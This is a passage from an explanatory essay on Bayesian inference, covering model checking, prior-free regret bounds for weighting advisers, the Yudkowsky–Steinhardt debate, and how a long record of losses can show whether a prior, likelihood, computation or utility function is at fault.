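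Gelman and Shalizi disagree with the strict Bayesian, who would say that anyone who suspects the model should add the alternatives to it and update as usual. They argue that nobody can list all the alternatives, and that adding a "none of the above" hypothesis would change the results substantially. They also deny that Savage's axioms settle the matter, because people can write axioms for many learning procedures, and preferring Savage's requires evidence that they lead to good results.

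A weakness of this position is that it gives no general rule for choosing which features to check or how to change a model that fails. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) notes that Gelman himself considers the philosophy underdeveloped.

### Guarantees that need no prior

Steinhardt prefers methods whose guarantees hold whatever process generates the data. Suppose a gambler hears advice from $N$ people before each horse race. A standard method starts by giving each adviser equal weight. After each race, the gambler multiplies each adviser's weight by $e^{-\lambda\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that adviser's loss on a scale from 0 to 1, and then divides the next stake in proportion to the new weights. With $\lambda$ chosen to suit the number of races $T$, the gambler's average loss exceeds that of the best adviser by at most

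$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

With a billion advisers, the bound is 0.10 after 1,000 races and 0.01 after 100,000. It holds for any sequence of results, even if an opponent chooses them. But it only compares the gambler with the best adviser, so a gambler whose billion advisers are all bad will do badly. Gelman and Shalizi add that such bounds are retrospective and give no information about cases not yet observed.

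The Bayesian rule has a similar guarantee when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A Bayesian who starts by giving each adviser a probability of $1/N$ gives the whole record at least $1/N$ times the probability that the best adviser gave it. Therefore

$$-\ln\sum_{k=1}^N\frac1N\,p_k(D)\;\le\;-\ln p_{\text{best}}(D)+\ln N$$

With a billion advisers, the total excess loss is at most 20.7, no matter how long the series is. Steinhardt points out that the "non-Bayesian" strategy is ordinary Bayesian updating for this loss, but that other losses lead to other strategies. In horse-race betting, the gambler's formula looks like Bayes' rule, but $e^{-\lambda\ell}$ is not a likelihood.

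Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum where the essay appeared, replied that Bayesianism is a background theory of knowledge, not a collection of algorithms, and that whenever a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation. Steinhardt answered that a tool can be extremely useful without being a universal standard. He added that minimax rules are also complete decision rules, with guarantees that many Bayesian "local optima" lack. Another participant mentioned an algorithm for learning causal structure in a setting where, as far as they knew, nobody could write down the likelihood. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* later objected that people usually discover good statistical methods by following principles other than Bayesian ones.

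Yudkowsky mainly discusses how to judge a method and Steinhardt how to find one, so both can be partly right. A Bayesian explanation is most useful when it leads to a better rule. For example, Parpart and colleagues' analysis of tallying led to weaker priors that predicted better.

### What a record of losses shows

One bad outcome doesn't make a choice irrational. The gambler was right to decline the 65-cent contract if the chance of heads was 60%, even if the next flip was another head.

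A long record can show more, because the Bayesian rule comes with a forecast of its user's utility. Let $m_t$ be the expected utility in round $t$, calculated beforehand, $s_t$ its standard deviation and $u_t$ the utility the person actually gets. If the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact, then over a long series

$$Z=\frac{\sum_t(u_t-m_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t s_t^2}}$$

should behave roughly like a draw from a standard normal distribution. A value of −5 would be very hard to explain by bad luck.

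The shop that assumes too small a standard deviation is an example. Once it has learned the mean, it expects to pay 206 dollars a week, with a standard deviation of 225 dollars. By its own calculations, the total over 50 weeks should have a standard deviation of only about 1,600 dollars, but on average the shop pays about 21,000 dollars more than it expected.

A bad record does not itself identify which part of the analysis is wrong, but further tests can:

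- If the losses continue however much data the person has about the same unknown, the likelihood is the likely cause, as in the shop.
- If the losses occur across many separate problems and shrink as the data on each one increase, the prior is probably at fault. A gambler with a uniform prior who bets on 100 different coins after three tosses of each expects to gain 3.75 dollars, with a standard deviation of 2.10. If the coins are all fair, the gambler loses 1.88 dollars on average, and more tosses of each coin would help.
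- If the results change when the person runs the calculation for longer, the computation was inaccurate, as Harvey and colleagues suspected in the portfolio game.
- If the forecasts are accurate but the person is unhappy with the results, the utility function may not describe what they want.

A long series of bets on one unknown can amount to a single test of the prior. In the first section, a thousand people who bet on the same 0.8 coin won about 57 dollars more in total with the plug-in rule than with the Bayesian rule. If each person had bet on a new coin, this difference would have been about nine standard deviations from what the uniform prior implies. But they all bet on one coin, and the uniform prior gives a 35% probability to a coin above 0.65, where the plug-in rule beats the Bayesian rule on average.

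The same applies to an investor who does worse than an equally weighted portfolio for 50 years in one share market. That record counts against the investor's prior only if the prior gave little probability to markets in which this would happen. The flat prior fails this test badly because it favours implausibly high Sharpe ratios.

A record of wins by simple rules doesn't count directly against maximising expected utility. If the forecasts are right, a rival with the same information can beat the Bayesian rule only by luck, and if they are wrong, a defender can always blame the forecasts. It is easier to test whether people who choose priors in the usual ways do better than people who use simple rules. The portfolio studies offer evidence on this, and default priors did poorly in them. But *Cognitive success* notes that no method of learning from experience is reliable in every environment,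 so even a long record supports a rule only for similar problems.
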